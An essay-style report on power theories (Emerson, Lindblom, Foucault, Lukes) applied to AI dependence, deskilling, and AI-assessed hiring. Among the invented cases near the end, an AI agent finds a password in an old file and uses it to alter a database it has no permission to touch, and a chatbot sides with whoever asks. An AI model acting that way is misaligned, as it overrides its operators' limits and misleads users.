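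Heitzig and Potham leave practical estimation to a later paper. One rough approach would be to give volunteers randomly chosen goals and count how many they attain. Suppose tenants try 20 tasks, such as getting a repair done or finding a cheaper flat, and succeed at each half the time. Squaring the success rates and adding them gives 5, or about 2.3 bits. If an assistant raised every success rate to 80 percent, the figure would rise to about 3.7 bits. But the result would depend heavily on who wrote the list of tasks, so the objection about assumed goals would apply here too.

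Reliance is probably the easiest of these quantities to estimate, because it can be calculated from the results of an experiment that measures Dahl's M. If an adviser recommends an action that a person would take with probability p without the advice, Oberman's model implies that M = ε(1 − p), where ε is reliance. For the first group of claims in the invented benefits office, where advice raised refusals from 40 to 70 percent, reliance is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. For the second group, reliance is only 0.35/0.95, about 0.37, even though M was higher, because the advice could have changed far more decisions.

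Repeating the experiment every month would show whether reliance grows as the equation predicts. From readings of 0.100, 0.188 and 0.265, researchers could work out η and δ, then use the equation to predict a fourth reading of about 0.334. A fourth reading far from that value would be evidence against the equation. Real readings would contain errors, so researchers would need many more people and months than this example suggests.

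The guarantee is much harder to measure, because it depends on the worst advice the system could give. Nobody could ethically give that advice to real claimants, so researchers would have to use copies of old files, and officials may be more or less careful with these than with real cases.

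## Power that comes from dependence and social structure

The commuter in Oberman's model gives her navigation app power by following its advice. Dependence can also create power, even if nobody gives any advice. If a town gets all its water from one company, the council will hesitate to offend that company. This is a simple case of structural power, which comes from positions, dependence and rules, and doesn't require specific commands.

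### Emerson's rule

In *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962), the sociologist Richard Emerson proposed that A's power over B equals B's dependence on A:

Pab = Dba

B's dependence on A rises with how much B values what A can provide or withhold, and falls as B finds it easier to get the same thing elsewhere. The cost of the alternatives matters too, since a job offer in another city is little help to someone who can't afford to move. Emerson didn't say how these factors combine, because he thought that was a question for research.

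Emerson defined A's power over B as the amount of B's resistance that A could overcome. This power is a disposition, and observers see it only when A demands something that B doesn't want to do. Because power belongs to a relationship, Emerson thought that saying "X has power" is empty unless we add over whom. The same objection applies to any single ranking of a city's leaders by power.

Dependence usually runs in both directions, so a second equation, Pba = Dab, sets B's power over A equal to A's dependence on B. A's advantage is the difference between A's power over B and B's power over A. If these are equal, neither side has an advantage, but each may still have enormous control over the other, as when two people can't live without each other.

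Suppose a hospital relies on a few interpreters because nobody else in the area speaks its patients' languages. If they refuse to work nights without extra pay, the hospital will probably give in. The hospital then buys an AI interpreting system. The interpreters need their wages as much as before, but the hospital needs them less, so they have lost power over the hospital. This is true even if the hospital keeps all of them and never mentions the system in a pay dispute. The hospital has also begun to depend on the system's supplier.

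Emerson calls the rule a premise, but it isn't true by definition, because he defines power by the resistance A can overcome and dependence by B's wants and alternatives. Researchers could therefore measure the two separately, and the results probably wouldn't match when B depends on something that nobody can withhold. For example, a hospital may rely heavily on a model that its developer has published for anyone to run, but the developer can't threaten to take back the hospital's copy.

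### How people respond to dependence

Emerson derived four ways an unequal relationship can become more equal. The hospital could decide it needs the system less, or it could find other sources, for example by keeping interpreters on call. The supplier could come to value the hospital more, perhaps as a prestigious customer. Or the hospital could reduce the supplier's alternatives by joining with other hospitals in the region to negotiate as a group.

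He contrasted these with what he called cost reduction, in which the weaker party changes its values so that giving in hurts less. Staff who once objected to the supplier's recording of patients' conversations might come to see it as normal. The hospital would remain just as dependent on the supplier and just as exposed to its next demand. The result resembles Lukes's third dimension of power, though the supplier need not have tried to change anyone's mind.

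### Dependence on a model, a supplier or AI in general

Suppose the supplier built its interpreting system on a language model that another company developed. The hospital pays $200,000 a year and expects to use the system for three years, or $600,000 in total. If the developer withdrew the model, the hospital would have to spend $40,000 testing the system with a different model. A competing supplier would charge $260,000 a year plus $120,000 for installation and training, or $900,000 over three years. Going back to human interpreters would cost $500,000 a year plus $300,000 for recruitment, or $1.8 million over three years.

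| What the hospital would have to replace | Extra cost over three years | Who gains power from this |
|---|---|---|
| The model | $40,000 | The model's developer |
| The supplier | $300,000 | The supplier |
| AI in general | $1.2 million | Anyone who could cut off every supplier |

Over the three years, the supplier could raise its price by almost $300,000 before the hospital would save money by leaving. It couldn't get $1.2 million, because the hospital would take the competitor's offer instead. Only a cartel of suppliers, or a government that could ban such systems, could exploit the hospital's dependence on AI in general. Competition limits each supplier's power but doesn't make it easier for the hospital to manage without AI.

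### OpenAI and Cursor

Cursor, a program for writing code with AI, is in the supplier's position. It offers its customers models from several developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI. In August 2026, Elon Musk's company SpaceX bought Cursor for $60 billion. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it intended to stop supplying models to Cursor, and proposed November 12 as the cutoff date. Until then, Cursor would keep the existing models but get no new ones. OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service. Musk had admitted under oath that his AI company, xAI, had violated those terms.

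By Emerson's rule, Cursor didn't depend much on OpenAI. Its chief executive, Michael Truell, said OpenAI's models accounted for about 5 percent of user traffic, according to Business Today's *OpenAI vs Elon Musk* (2026). Within hours of OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic said it would add computing capacity for its models in Cursor. But Truell was trying to negotiate, so he had reason to sound unworried, and the 5 percent might have included work that other models did badly.

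Some of Cursor's customers were more dependent on OpenAI than the company was. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) explained that they could pay OpenAI directly and connect their own account to Cursor, but this would not work with autocomplete or background agents. They could also install OpenAI's own coding tool inside Cursor or switch to another developer's model. Anyone who switched developers would have stopped depending on OpenAI but would have depended on AI in general as much as before.

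Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* that OpenAI extended the cutoff deadline when it arrived, and the cutoff never happened. On December 2, OpenAI announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had just renamed the program Grok Build. The agreement keeps OpenAI's models in Grok Build, adds its advanced Astra models and strengthens the protections on how SpaceX can use the models and their output.

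OpenAI got stronger protections and SpaceX got newer models, but it is hard to say who prevailed because the companies have published neither the financial terms nor the details of the protections. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* relays unconfirmed guesses by the news site TechCrunch that OpenAI wanted more revenue before its stock market listing and that SpaceX hoped to rent data centers to OpenAI. If those guesses are right, each company had something the other wanted, and OpenAI would have lost something by carrying out its threat.

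The case shows that a supplier's power can change for reasons unrelated to the quality of its models. OpenAI's contract let it cancel within a limited period after a change of ownership, so the sale of Cursor gave OpenAI an option it didn't have the week before. But OpenAI never cut off access, so the case doesn't show how much customers would have lost.

### Whether doctors lose skills

People who stop practicing a skill may find it harder to go back to working without AI. The best-known measurements come from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the large bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination.

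*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) compared more than 1,400 colonoscopies that experienced doctors in Poland performed without AI, some before their clinics introduced it and some after. HMP Global Learning Network, a medical news publisher, reports that the share of colonoscopies in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval for this 6-point drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. In an analysis that also included patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31 percent lower after exposure to AI.

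This was an observational study, so something else might have changed when the clinics introduced AI. Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, who warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. For example, the clinics performed many more colonoscopies in the later period, and busier doctors may miss more. A comparison with clinics that never introduced AI would have helped rule out changes that affected all clinics at the time.

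A newer Norwegian trial found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies at three clinics. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers recorded how often the doctors found at least one polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) of 5 millimeters or more:

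| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing access to the AI than before having it. The less experienced doctors improved while they had it, but their rate afterward was not significantly better than their initial rate once the researchers accounted for differences among doctors.

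The Norwegian result doesn't refute the Polish one. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors allows for a fall from 28.3 to about 23 percent. These doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it. The trial counted only larger polyps, but doctors might first lose the ability to spot small ones. Three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. No comparison group worked without AI throughout.

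Training with AI might even improve later performance. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI scored better on quality measures than those who had trained conventionally. But the study looked back at the records of only six doctors, so a few talented trainees could explain the difference.

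Together, these studies give reason to worry about skill loss but don't establish that it happens. If it does, it makes hospitals more dependent on AI in general. It doesn't by itself give any one supplier much power, because a hospital that needs AI may still be able to buy it from another supplier.

### What happens when access stops

An outage or a ban tests dependence more directly, because people lose a tool at a time they didn't choose. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT from the end of March 2023 until late April. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky used records from the code-sharing site GitHub to compare programmers in Italy with those in other European countries. In their first analysis, of more than 8,000 users, the Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two business days and then recovered.

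The recovery doesn't show that the programmers could manage without ChatGPT. The researchers also found a rise in the use of tools for getting around internet blocks, so some people probably recovered by regaining access. People who go to that much trouble to keep a tool may depend on it more than those who accept its loss.

The initial drop is also uncertain. In a later analysis of more than 36,000 users, Kreitmeir and Raschky found that less experienced programmers produced more and better code shortly after the ban, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. Because the result changes this much with the sample and the measure of output, it is weak evidence about how dependent programmers were. ChatGPT was also only four months old, so few people could have forgotten how to work without it.

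Short interruptions can also mismeasure dependence. Someone who loses a tool for an afternoon may put off the work until evening, which makes her look more dependent than she is, or she may get by on a stock of finished drafts, which makes her look less dependent. A longer interruption avoids both problems but gives people time to find substitutes, so it measures how well they adapt to losing the tool.

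### Governments that anticipate investors

Dependence can also affect what people do when nobody threatens to withhold anything. The political scientist Charles Lindblom based his account of business influence on this idea in *Politics and Markets* (1977). He argued that in a market economy, private businesses make decisions that matter to everyone, such as where to build factories and how many people to hire. A government can forbid them to do certain things, but it can't order them to invest, so it has to offer them inducements. Since voters blame politicians for unemployment, officials give businesses' needs special attention even when nobody bribes or lobbies them.

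In a 1982 article, "The Market as Prison", Lindblom described how the market punishes reforms automatically. If a new law makes an industry less profitable, its managers invest less and some workers lose their jobs. The managers needn't want to punish the government or even think about the law's purpose. Officials who foresee this may drop a proposal before anyone objects, much as people in Gary did with U.S. Steel.

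Critics replied that businesses often lose. The political scientist David Vogel noted that American companies lost a series of fights over consumer and environmental regulation in the late 1960s and early 1970s. Jacob Hacker and Paul Pierson argued in 2002 that this kind of influence varies with how easily companies can leave. They said American businesses lost much of it in the 1930s, when social policy moved from the states to the federal government, because a factory can move to another state more easily than to another country. Emerson's rule explains why the ability to leave matters, since a government depends less on investors who cannot easily do so.

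A ministry that wants a data center might similarly drop planned outside audits of AI systems because it expects the developer would otherwise build elsewhere. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues observe that governments are deregulating AI in the name of innovation and competitiveness while companies warn that compliance costs will drive development abroad. This fits Lindblom's account, but the warnings are ordinary lobbying, and some officials may believe the rules were bad. Evidence for Lindblom's mechanism would have to show that officials wanted stricter rules and gave them up because they expected companies to leave.

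### Four kinds of power, and whether structure is one

In 2005, Michael Barnett and Raymond Duvall, who study international relations, published a scheme that distinguishes direct control from these less visible forms of power. They asked whether power works through what particular actors do or through the social relations that make people who they are. They also asked whether the connection between the parties is direct or diffuse. The answers produce four types, illustrated here with AI:

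| | Through what actors do | Through the relations that make people who they are |
|---|---|---|
| Direct connection | Compulsory: a supplier threatens to cut off a hospital that won't share its data | Structural: a hospital redefines its interpreters as checkers of an AI system's output |
| Diffuse connection | Institutional: a contract between two companies determines which models thousands of programmers can use | Productive: a system's categories affect which people count as risky or normal |

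Barnett and Duvall use "structural" more narrowly than this report, which also applies it to most of what they call institutional power. For them, structural power concerns positions that exist only in relation to each other, such as employer and employee. The interpreters' new position gives them less say over what patients hear, and in time they may come to see catching the system's errors as an interpreter's purpose. Productive power is close to Foucault's account of classification and norms.

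A common objection is that a social structure can cause outcomes without having power over anyone, just as a drought can make people go hungry without having power over them. Lazar leans toward this view. He grants that roles, incentives and norms make certain outcomes more likely for certain people, and that we would speak of power if we could trace the same effects to somebody's decision. But he prefers to reserve the word for relations between agents. He argues that other concepts can describe how structures distribute benefits and burdens, but none can describe what it is for one agent to have power over another.

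The reply is that a structure, unlike a drought, consists of things people do and could do differently, and that it determines who has power over whom. Lazar accepts the second point, and gives the example of the American legal system, including its police and criminal courts, which he thinks puts White Americans in a position of power over Black Americans. The smaller remaining disagreement is whether the structure itself has power or only gives it to people, which is part of the wider question of whether anything without intentions can hold power.

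The test for telling power from luck also helps with Lindblom's investors. They have power if they could have gotten a different policy had they wanted one. A developer choosing where to build a large data center has power over the government because it might win either stricter or looser rules by making them a condition of building there. Thousands of savers who each sell a few shares when profits fall may together affect the government just as much, but their effect is less like power because they can't use it to get a different policy.

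### Detecting dependence

The simplest measure of dependence is the cost of switching. The hospital can estimate it by asking competitors for quotes and adding the cost of moving records, testing the new system and retraining staff. It should repeat the estimate every year, because the cost may rise without anyone deciding that it should. If each department builds its own forms and habits around the system, for example, an extra cost of $300,000 could become $600,000 under the same contract. Money is an incomplete measure, since a hospital that could afford to switch might still need six months to do it safely.

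Planned periods without the system can reveal problems that a price quote leaves out. To separate dependence on the supplier from dependence on AI in general, the hospital could randomly assign some weeks to its usual system, some to a competitor's and some to human interpreters. If patients wait twice as long only in the weeks with human interpreters, the hospital depends on AI but not much on its supplier. It should also check the accuracy of the interpreting, because staff under pressure may keep up the pace but make more mistakes. Staff can prepare for a planned period, so the results will probably underestimate the harm of a sudden cutoff.

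Signs that an institution adjusts in advance are harder to interpret. A council might remove the free-text comment box from its housing form because its AI system handles free text badly. The form's version history would show when this happened, and officials' messages might show why. But institutions have always designed forms to suit their equipment, and the change is a loss only if somebody wanted the comments. To find out, researchers would have to ask applicants and caseworkers what they can no longer say or learn.

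A more revealing test is to watch what happens when an alternative appears. Suppose a city has never asked its only AI supplier for an outside audit, but starts demanding audits from both suppliers when a second enters the market. The city may have already wanted audits and kept quiet because it expected a refusal. It may also have learned about audits from the new supplier, or reacted to a recent scandal. Comparing it with similar cities that still have only one supplier would help rule out the scandal, and minutes or drafts from before the second supplier arrived could show whether officials already wanted an audit.

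## Power through classification and norms: Foucault's account

A supplier can pressure a hospital because it could withhold something the hospital needs. The French historian and philosopher Michel Foucault (1926–1984) was more interested in power that works without demands or threats. He thought that schools, prisons and clinics exercise this power by classifying people and supplying the standards people use to judge themselves. Software that scores job applicants could do the same without anyone seizing control.

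### Discipline

In *Discipline and Punish* (1975), Foucault described how armies, schools, workshops and prisons came to train people as well as punish them. Discipline, in his sense, combines observation, comparison with a norm, and correction. For example, a teacher watches her pupils, ranks them by their test results, and gives extra exercises to those who fall behind.

Foucault's best-known illustration is the Panopticon, a prison that the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham designed in the late eighteenth century. Guards in a central tower can see into every cell, but the prisoners can't see whether anyone is in the tower. Since a guard might be watching at any moment, a prisoner has reason to behave all the time and ends up supervising himself.

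Ranking pupils against a norm differs from giving them a command. A soldier who is told to close a gate has obeyed once the gate is closed, but a pupil who tries to meet a norm is never finished, because she could always rank higher. The ranking also affects pupils who have broken no rule. The teacher is part of the system too, since inspectors grade her.

### Kinds of people

Foucault also argued that power both prevents things and produces them, including knowledge and kinds of people. In *The Subject and Power*, Foucault (1982) discusses practices that divide people from others or within themselves. His examples are the mad and the sane, the sick and the healthy, and criminals and "good boys".

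For example, a court convicts a man of one theft, but the prison staff record his upbringing, habits and temperament. Experts use many such records to describe a type of person, the delinquent, who is likely to steal again. After the man's release, the police watch him and employers turn him away because they see him as a delinquent, and he may come to see himself as one. The experts needed the prison's records to describe the type, and their description gives officials a reason to keep watching him.

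Classifying someone can change how others see him and how he sees himself, whereas a command leaves open what kind of person he is. Lukes's third dimension of power comes close to this idea, but Lukes asks what people would want without someone else's power over them. Foucault thought that power helps to form people, including what they want, so in his view there is no self untouched by power to compare them with.

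### Governing through people's own choices

According to *Tracing Foucault's Evolving Concept of Subjectivation*, Foucault's 1982 essay defines government as "the conduct of conduct", where "conduct" means both leading people and the way people behave. Foucault called this kind of rule governmentality, which means arranging the conditions under which people govern themselves. It requires people who could act differently. Foucault did not count chaining a slave as a relation of power, because a man in chains has no choices to influence.

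Foucault gave an example in his 1978 lectures. French officials had long tried to prevent food shortages by capping the price of grain and banning hoarding. Some eighteenth-century economists recommended letting the price rise instead, because a high price would lead many merchants to bring grain from elsewhere without being ordered to, which would end the shortage. Rouvroy and Berns (2013), in *Gouvernementalité algorithmique et perspectives d'émancipation*, quote the distinction Foucault drew in these lectures. The law forbids and discipline prescribes, while this third approach does neither and instead responds to something already happening in a way that cancels it or keeps it within limits.

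### Algorithmic governmentality

Antoinette Rouvroy and Thomas Berns think data analysis has turned this third approach into something new. They define algorithmic governmentality as a way of governing that relies on automatically collecting, combining and analyzing huge amounts of data to model, anticipate and influence what people might do.

They divide it into three stages that overlap in practice. First, companies and governments store the traces people leave when they shop, travel or write. People hardly mind, because each trace seems trivial and nobody yet knows what it will be used for. Second, software searches the data for correlations without starting from a hypothesis. Third, organizations use the resulting profiles to anticipate what individuals will do, and increasingly act on those individuals' surroundings instead of on the individuals themselves.

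Lazar's example of acting on surroundings is the four-foot boundary that Meta put around each user's avatar in its virtual world, Horizons. The boundary stops users from forcing their way into another person's space, so Meta doesn't have to catch or punish anyone for doing so. Lazar also compares Foucault's governmentality to the way software creates options, such as when a social network suggests people to befriend.

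Rouvroy and Berns claim that this way of governing avoids "reflexive human subjects". Discipline gives a person a norm to measure herself against, but a profile may be invisible to the person it describes, and nobody asks her to account for herself. Rouvroy and Berns imagine a traveler who finds a flight from Brussels to Pisa for 180 euros. She checks other websites, and when she returns half an hour later the price is 230 euros, because the airline's software has classified her as a captive customer. Alarmed, she buys the ticket before she has properly thought about whether she wants it.

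They present this as an illustration and give no data on any airline's prices. They also add that the traveler could get the old price back by switching to another computer. This partly weakens their argument, because anyone who knows this trick has thought about her profile and escaped it.

Their point about errors is more convincing. A pupil who gets a wrong grade can embarrass the school by showing her work, but an honest claimant flagged by a fraud detection system may do little to discredit it. Its operators can treat the case as more data for refining the model, and if they care only about missing no real fraud, they may not even regard a false alarm as a failure.

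### Following a job application

Suppose a firm wants software to assess applicants for an office job. Its managers decide it should score analytical thinking, and somebody labels old applications as strong or weak. The software then scores new applicants by their written answers. Applicants compare experiences, and careers advisers start telling people that the phrase "data-driven" helps. The next year, more applications contain the phrase, and the firm uses that year's applications to update the software.

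Say that 20 of the first 100 applicants use the phrase. Ten of them are good analysts, compared with 10 of the other 80. The phrase is useful evidence at this stage, since half of those who use it are good, compared with one in eight of the rest. The next year, another 40 of 100 otherwise similar applicants add it on advice, and only five of those are good analysts:

| | Use the phrase | Good analysts among them | Good analysts among the rest |
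|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 20 | 10 (50%) | 10 of 80 (12.5%) |
| Second year | 60 | 15 (25%) | 5 of 40 (12.5%) |
| Once everyone uses it | 100 | 20 (20%) | none left |

The effect of this on the software depends on how the firm updates it. If the firm trains it on who got hired, nearly all the successful applications will contain the phrase, so the software may favor the phrase more even as the phrase becomes less informative. If the firm trains it on how well people later did the job, the software should gradually stop favoring the phrase. The managers may not realize that this choice determines whether the norm reinforces itself.

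The applicants started describing themselves as "data-driven", although nobody ordered them to and the firm may not have wanted them to. The software's next version will treat those descriptions as facts about what applicants are like.

### How people present themselves to an AI

Applicants seem to adjust in this way even when nobody tells them what scores well. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports 12 studies with 13,342 participants. People described themselves as more analytical and less intuitive when they thought an AI was assessing them.

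In one experiment, people rated how analytically they approach tasks on a seven-point scale. Those not being assessed averaged 5.42, those who expected a human assessor averaged 5.60, and those who expected an AI assessor averaged 5.85. People claimed to be more analytical when they expected either kind of assessor, but the increase was more than twice as large with an AI.

In other experiments, participants ranked eight qualities by how well the qualities described them. Four were analytical and four intuitive, and a good performance could earn a place in a pool of paid research participants. Adding up the ranks of the four analytical qualities gives a total between 10, if they took the top four places, and 26. A lower total means a more analytical self-portrait:

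| What the third group read or did | Human assessor | AI assessor | Third group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave reasons why they might be wrong about what the AI is good at | 20 | 18 | 20 |
| Gave a reason why the AI might focus on emotions and intuition | 20 | 19 | 21 |
| Read that an AI would assess them first but a human would decide | 20 | 18 | 19 |

The figures are medians, and the differences are modest. The first two rows show that the effect depends on what people believe an AI values. The software was the same for everyone, and writing down a single reason reversed the effect. The participants essentially conformed to a norm they had imagined, so an employer could change how applicants present themselves by changing how it describes its software. The third row suggests that giving a person the final decision reduces the effect without removing it.

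The experiments provide less evidence about who would actually get hired. Goergen and colleagues supposed that an employer hires people whose analytical score is above 6. By that rule, 27 percent of participants would have gotten the job with an AI assessor but not with a human one. But an employer that always hires the ten highest scorers would choose different people only if some applicants adjusted their answers more than others. Some people would also have scored above 6 in one session but not in another with the same kind of assessor.

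The evidence from real hiring is weaker. On the freelancing site Upwork, 278 people applied for one of two identical event-planning jobs. Those who read that an AI would assess them rated themselves as more analytical than the others did (4.41 versus 4.02 on a seven-point scale from intuitive to analytical), though the two groups may not have been alike. In a survey of 1,421 applicants who had taken a company's game-based test, those who suspected an algorithm reported adjusting their behavior more. The correlation was 0.12, so suspicion accounted for less than 2 percent of the variation in how much people said they adjusted.

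People may also change the work itself. In an experiment by Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026), in *When an AI Judges Your Work*, 208 online workers each wrote captions for 20 pictures and earned a dollar for every caption in the top 30 percent. Half knew that ChatGPT would judge them, and half knew that a graduate student would:

| | ChatGPT as judge | Human judge |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 251 characters | 229 characters |
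| Average time per caption | 85 seconds | 94 seconds |
| Captions with pasted text | 20.1% | 10.4% |
| Average grade from ChatGPT (out of 9) | 6.05 | 6.32 |
| Average grade from human graders (out of 9) | 5.07 | 4.97 |

The two kinds of grader disagreed about which group did better. When Almog and colleagues compared captions of equal length, both kinds preferred those by people who expected a human judge. That comparison is hard to interpret because the choice of judge also affected caption length. The difference in pasting is clearer, and suggests that workers felt freer to get outside help, perhaps from a chatbot, when they thought no person would read the result. Workers also said a high score from a human would please them more.

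### Is this still discipline?

These results count against the idea that algorithmic scoring bypasses reflection. The applicants knew they were being assessed, guessed what would score well and corrected themselves to fit. Foucault's prisoner does much the same when he sees the watchtower. Disclosure laws may make this self-correction more common. New York City's Local Law 144, for example, requires employers to tell candidates when they use automated tools to assess them.

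Rouvroy and Berns could reply that working out how to please a system is a narrow kind of reflection. An applicant who adds a phrase to her letter has had no chance to ask why the firm wants analytical people or to argue that it has misjudged her. They also say that profiles bypass people's understanding and will, not that people have lost them. This defense is reasonable, but it makes the contrast with discipline much smaller, since prisoners and pupils also seldom get to debate the norm.

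Their account works better for parts of hiring that applicants never see. Suppose software shows the firm's job advertisement mainly to people whose profiles resemble those of its current staff. Someone who never sees the advertisement cannot adapt to the software's criteria and has no rejection to complain about. The same firm may therefore bypass some people while disciplining others.

The prisoner in Foucault's Panopticon gradually makes the guard's standards his own, but many of the caption writers in the Almog experiment seem to have cared less about the standards when a machine applied them. People can adapt to a score without believing in it, as Scott's peasants did with their masters.

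### Converging styles

If many people adapt to the same norm, they may become more alike. Harvard Business Review's *How AI Assessment Tools Affect Job Candidates' Behavior* (2025) describes candidates as presenting a "potentially more homogeneous version of themselves". The word "potentially" is needed because a higher average doesn't show that candidates have become more alike. If every applicant raised her analytical score by half a point, the applicants would differ from one another as much as before. Researchers would have to show that the spread of scores had narrowed. Even a narrower spread could mislead on a seven-point scale with an average near 6, because people who already score high have little room to go higher.

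Writing tools provide more direct evidence. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024) describes an experiment in which 118 Indian and American participants wrote about cultural practices and values. Half of them, chosen at random, saw AI suggestions as they typed. The suggestions moved the Indian participants' writing toward Western styles. They also saved the Americans more work than the Indian participants, who had to put in more effort to get similar benefits.

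The writers were free to ignore every suggestion. But accepting one usually takes less effort than thinking of an alternative, so the tool makes some sentences easier to write than others. This is close to what Foucault meant by governing through people's own choices. A language model also tends to suggest wording that was common in its training text, which can give every user much the same standard. This conflicts with Rouvroy and Berns's claim that the new methods are free of averages and norms because a profile fits each individual.

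Vocabulary may be converging too. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, words that it uses unusually often, such as "delve", became much more common in scientific abstracts. That alone doesn't show that scientists' own style has changed, because a chatbot may have written or edited the abstracts. The same words have also become more common in recorded academic talks, which is better evidence, though some speakers may be reading from scripts written with a chatbot's help. An increase in spontaneous conversation would be stronger evidence, especially if it were larger among people who use chatbots often and began only after they started using them. Picking up a word is also a small change. People have long borrowed words from newspapers and television, and doing so may not change how they think.

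### Objections to Foucault's account

Lukes's main objection is that power belongs to agents, who can be held to account for it. If norms govern people and nobody in particular sets the norms, it is unclear whom to hold responsible. In the hiring example, the managers can be held responsible because they chose what to score and how to update the software, and could have chosen differently. But nobody chose the popular belief that an AI prefers analytical people, and this belief changed what participants did. As in the dispute over social structures, Lukes could call the belief an influence without calling it power.

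The American philosopher Nancy Fraser and the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas asked on what grounds anyone could criticize the power Foucault described. Foucault was suspicious of appeals to human nature, universal rights or people's real interests, because he thought power had shaped these ideas too. But his descriptions of prisons clearly read as criticism. Fraser asked why, on his account, anyone should resist domination. The same question applies to AI assessment. If no authentic self lies behind an applicant's self-description, it is hard to say what is wrong with making that description more analytical for an AI assessor.

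One reply comes from Foucault's own lecture "What Is Critique?", which Bunz (2022) applies to computing in *how not to be governed like this by our digital technologies*. Foucault described critique as the question of "how not to be governed like that". People who ask this question are objecting to a particular way of governing them, and they don't need a theory of a life free of all power to do so. For example, an applicant doesn't have to claim to know her true self to complain that a firm scores her by criteria it won't disclose.

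This reply explains how criticism can begin, but not which complaints are justified. A tax evader also doesn't want to be governed like that. To distinguish his complaint from the applicant's, critics need a standard from outside Foucault's account. They could use the republican standard and ask whether people can contest how others govern them. Fraser and Habermas therefore seem right that the account is incomplete, though Foucault's descriptions can still be accurate.

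A third objection is that if power is everywhere, identifying it in a situation tells us almost nothing about how that situation differs from others. A friend's raised eyebrow and a prison sentence would both count as power. Bahrami (2025) notes that Foucault called power "omnipresent" because it comes from everywhere, not because it includes everything.

Foucault's defenders can answer that something can be everywhere and still be measured, as air pressure is. In his later work, Foucault distinguished power relations that people can easily reverse from states of domination, which they can hardly reverse. This distinction helps only if researchers also say what they would expect to see if a norm had no power. If the norms in an AI assessment had no power over applicants, for example, applicants who knew about the assessment would describe themselves in the same way as those who didn't.

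### Detecting the power of a norm

Goergen and colleagues have already run the basic test, randomly varying what people know about their assessor. Their experiments show how people describe themselves during an assessment, but not whether the assessment changes them. Emanuel de Bellis, one of the three researchers, goes further in the University of St.Gallen's *Artificial intelligence assessment changes human behaviour*, saying, "We become what we believe AI wants to see." To test that claim, researchers could question the same people six months later, when nothing is at stake. If those who had faced AI assessment still described themselves as more analytical than the others, they would have partly adopted the norm as their own, whereas if the difference had disappeared, they had only been acting during the assessment.

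Researchers could test whether a category produces a kind of person by comparing people just above and just below its cutoff. Suppose a company's software labels employees "high potential" if they score 70 or more. Employees who score 69 and those who score 70 are nearly alike at first. If the second group is much more ambitious two years later, the label probably caused the difference. Interviews could help show whether the employees had come to see themselves differently or managers had just given them better work. The company could also withdraw the label and see whether people keep using it.

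The claim that profiles bypass reflection needs a different experiment, in which people agree to take part without knowing exactly what will change. A job site could reorder its advertisements by profile for a random group of users, record which jobs they apply for, and ask whether they noticed anything. It could then tell half of them how the ordering works, as in the disclosure test for persuasion. If few people noticed the ordering and its effect shrinks once they know, the effect depended largely on people not thinking about the ordering. If the effect stays the same, they may have considered the ordering and found it useful, or they may have had no practical way to search without it. A simple button to turn the ordering off would help to separate these explanations.

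## Whether a system without intentions can hold power

When software doesn't show a woman a job advertisement, she loses a chance to apply, even if the software's makers didn't intend this or know about it. Whether anyone or anything had power over her depends partly on what can hold power, and theorists disagree about that. Some accept only people and their organizations, others accept any system that acts independently enough, and some don't require an agent at all.

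Four invented cases help to compare these answers:

- A benefits office pays each claimant $900 a month minus half of what she earns. A simple program applies the formula.
- A video site's recommender learns from clicks which videos to show. It starts showing teenagers many more videos about dieting, although nobody at the company chose the subject.
- Millions of people ask a chatbot for advice about quarrels, and it tends to take the side of whoever is asking.
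- An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, has the job of speeding up a payroll program. It finds a password in an old file and uses it to change a database that it has no permission to touch.

Dahl's measure of power, M, can't identify who holds the power, because it doesn't depend on intent and could be above zero in all four cases. Dahl confined power to people, but mainly to keep his subject manageable. He noted that ordinary speech also applies the word to animals and objects, and thought scholars would have enough to study with human beings alone.

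### Only people and their organizations

In 1938, the philosopher Bertrand Russell defined power as the production of intended effects. If formulas, recommenders and chatbots intend nothing, they have no power by this definition. But the definition also excludes the unintended effects of people's decisions. If a video site's managers pursue clicks without ever thinking about dieting, and the site fills with dieting videos as a result, those videos would not count as an effect of anyone's power.

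Lukes avoids this result because, on his account, the company has power over the teenagers if it could have found out what its recommender was doing. He excludes machines for a different reason. In his preface for Circus Bazaar, he writes that we hold the powerful responsible and assume that their power advances their interests. He adds that AI models lack independent judgment, the capacity to tell the moral from the merely customary, and he thinks only humans have it.

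The capacity to tell morality from custom seems too much to require of a power-holder. A tyrant who lacks it still has power over his subjects. Lukes could reply that the tyrant at least has interests that his power serves, whereas it is unclear whether any AI system has interests.

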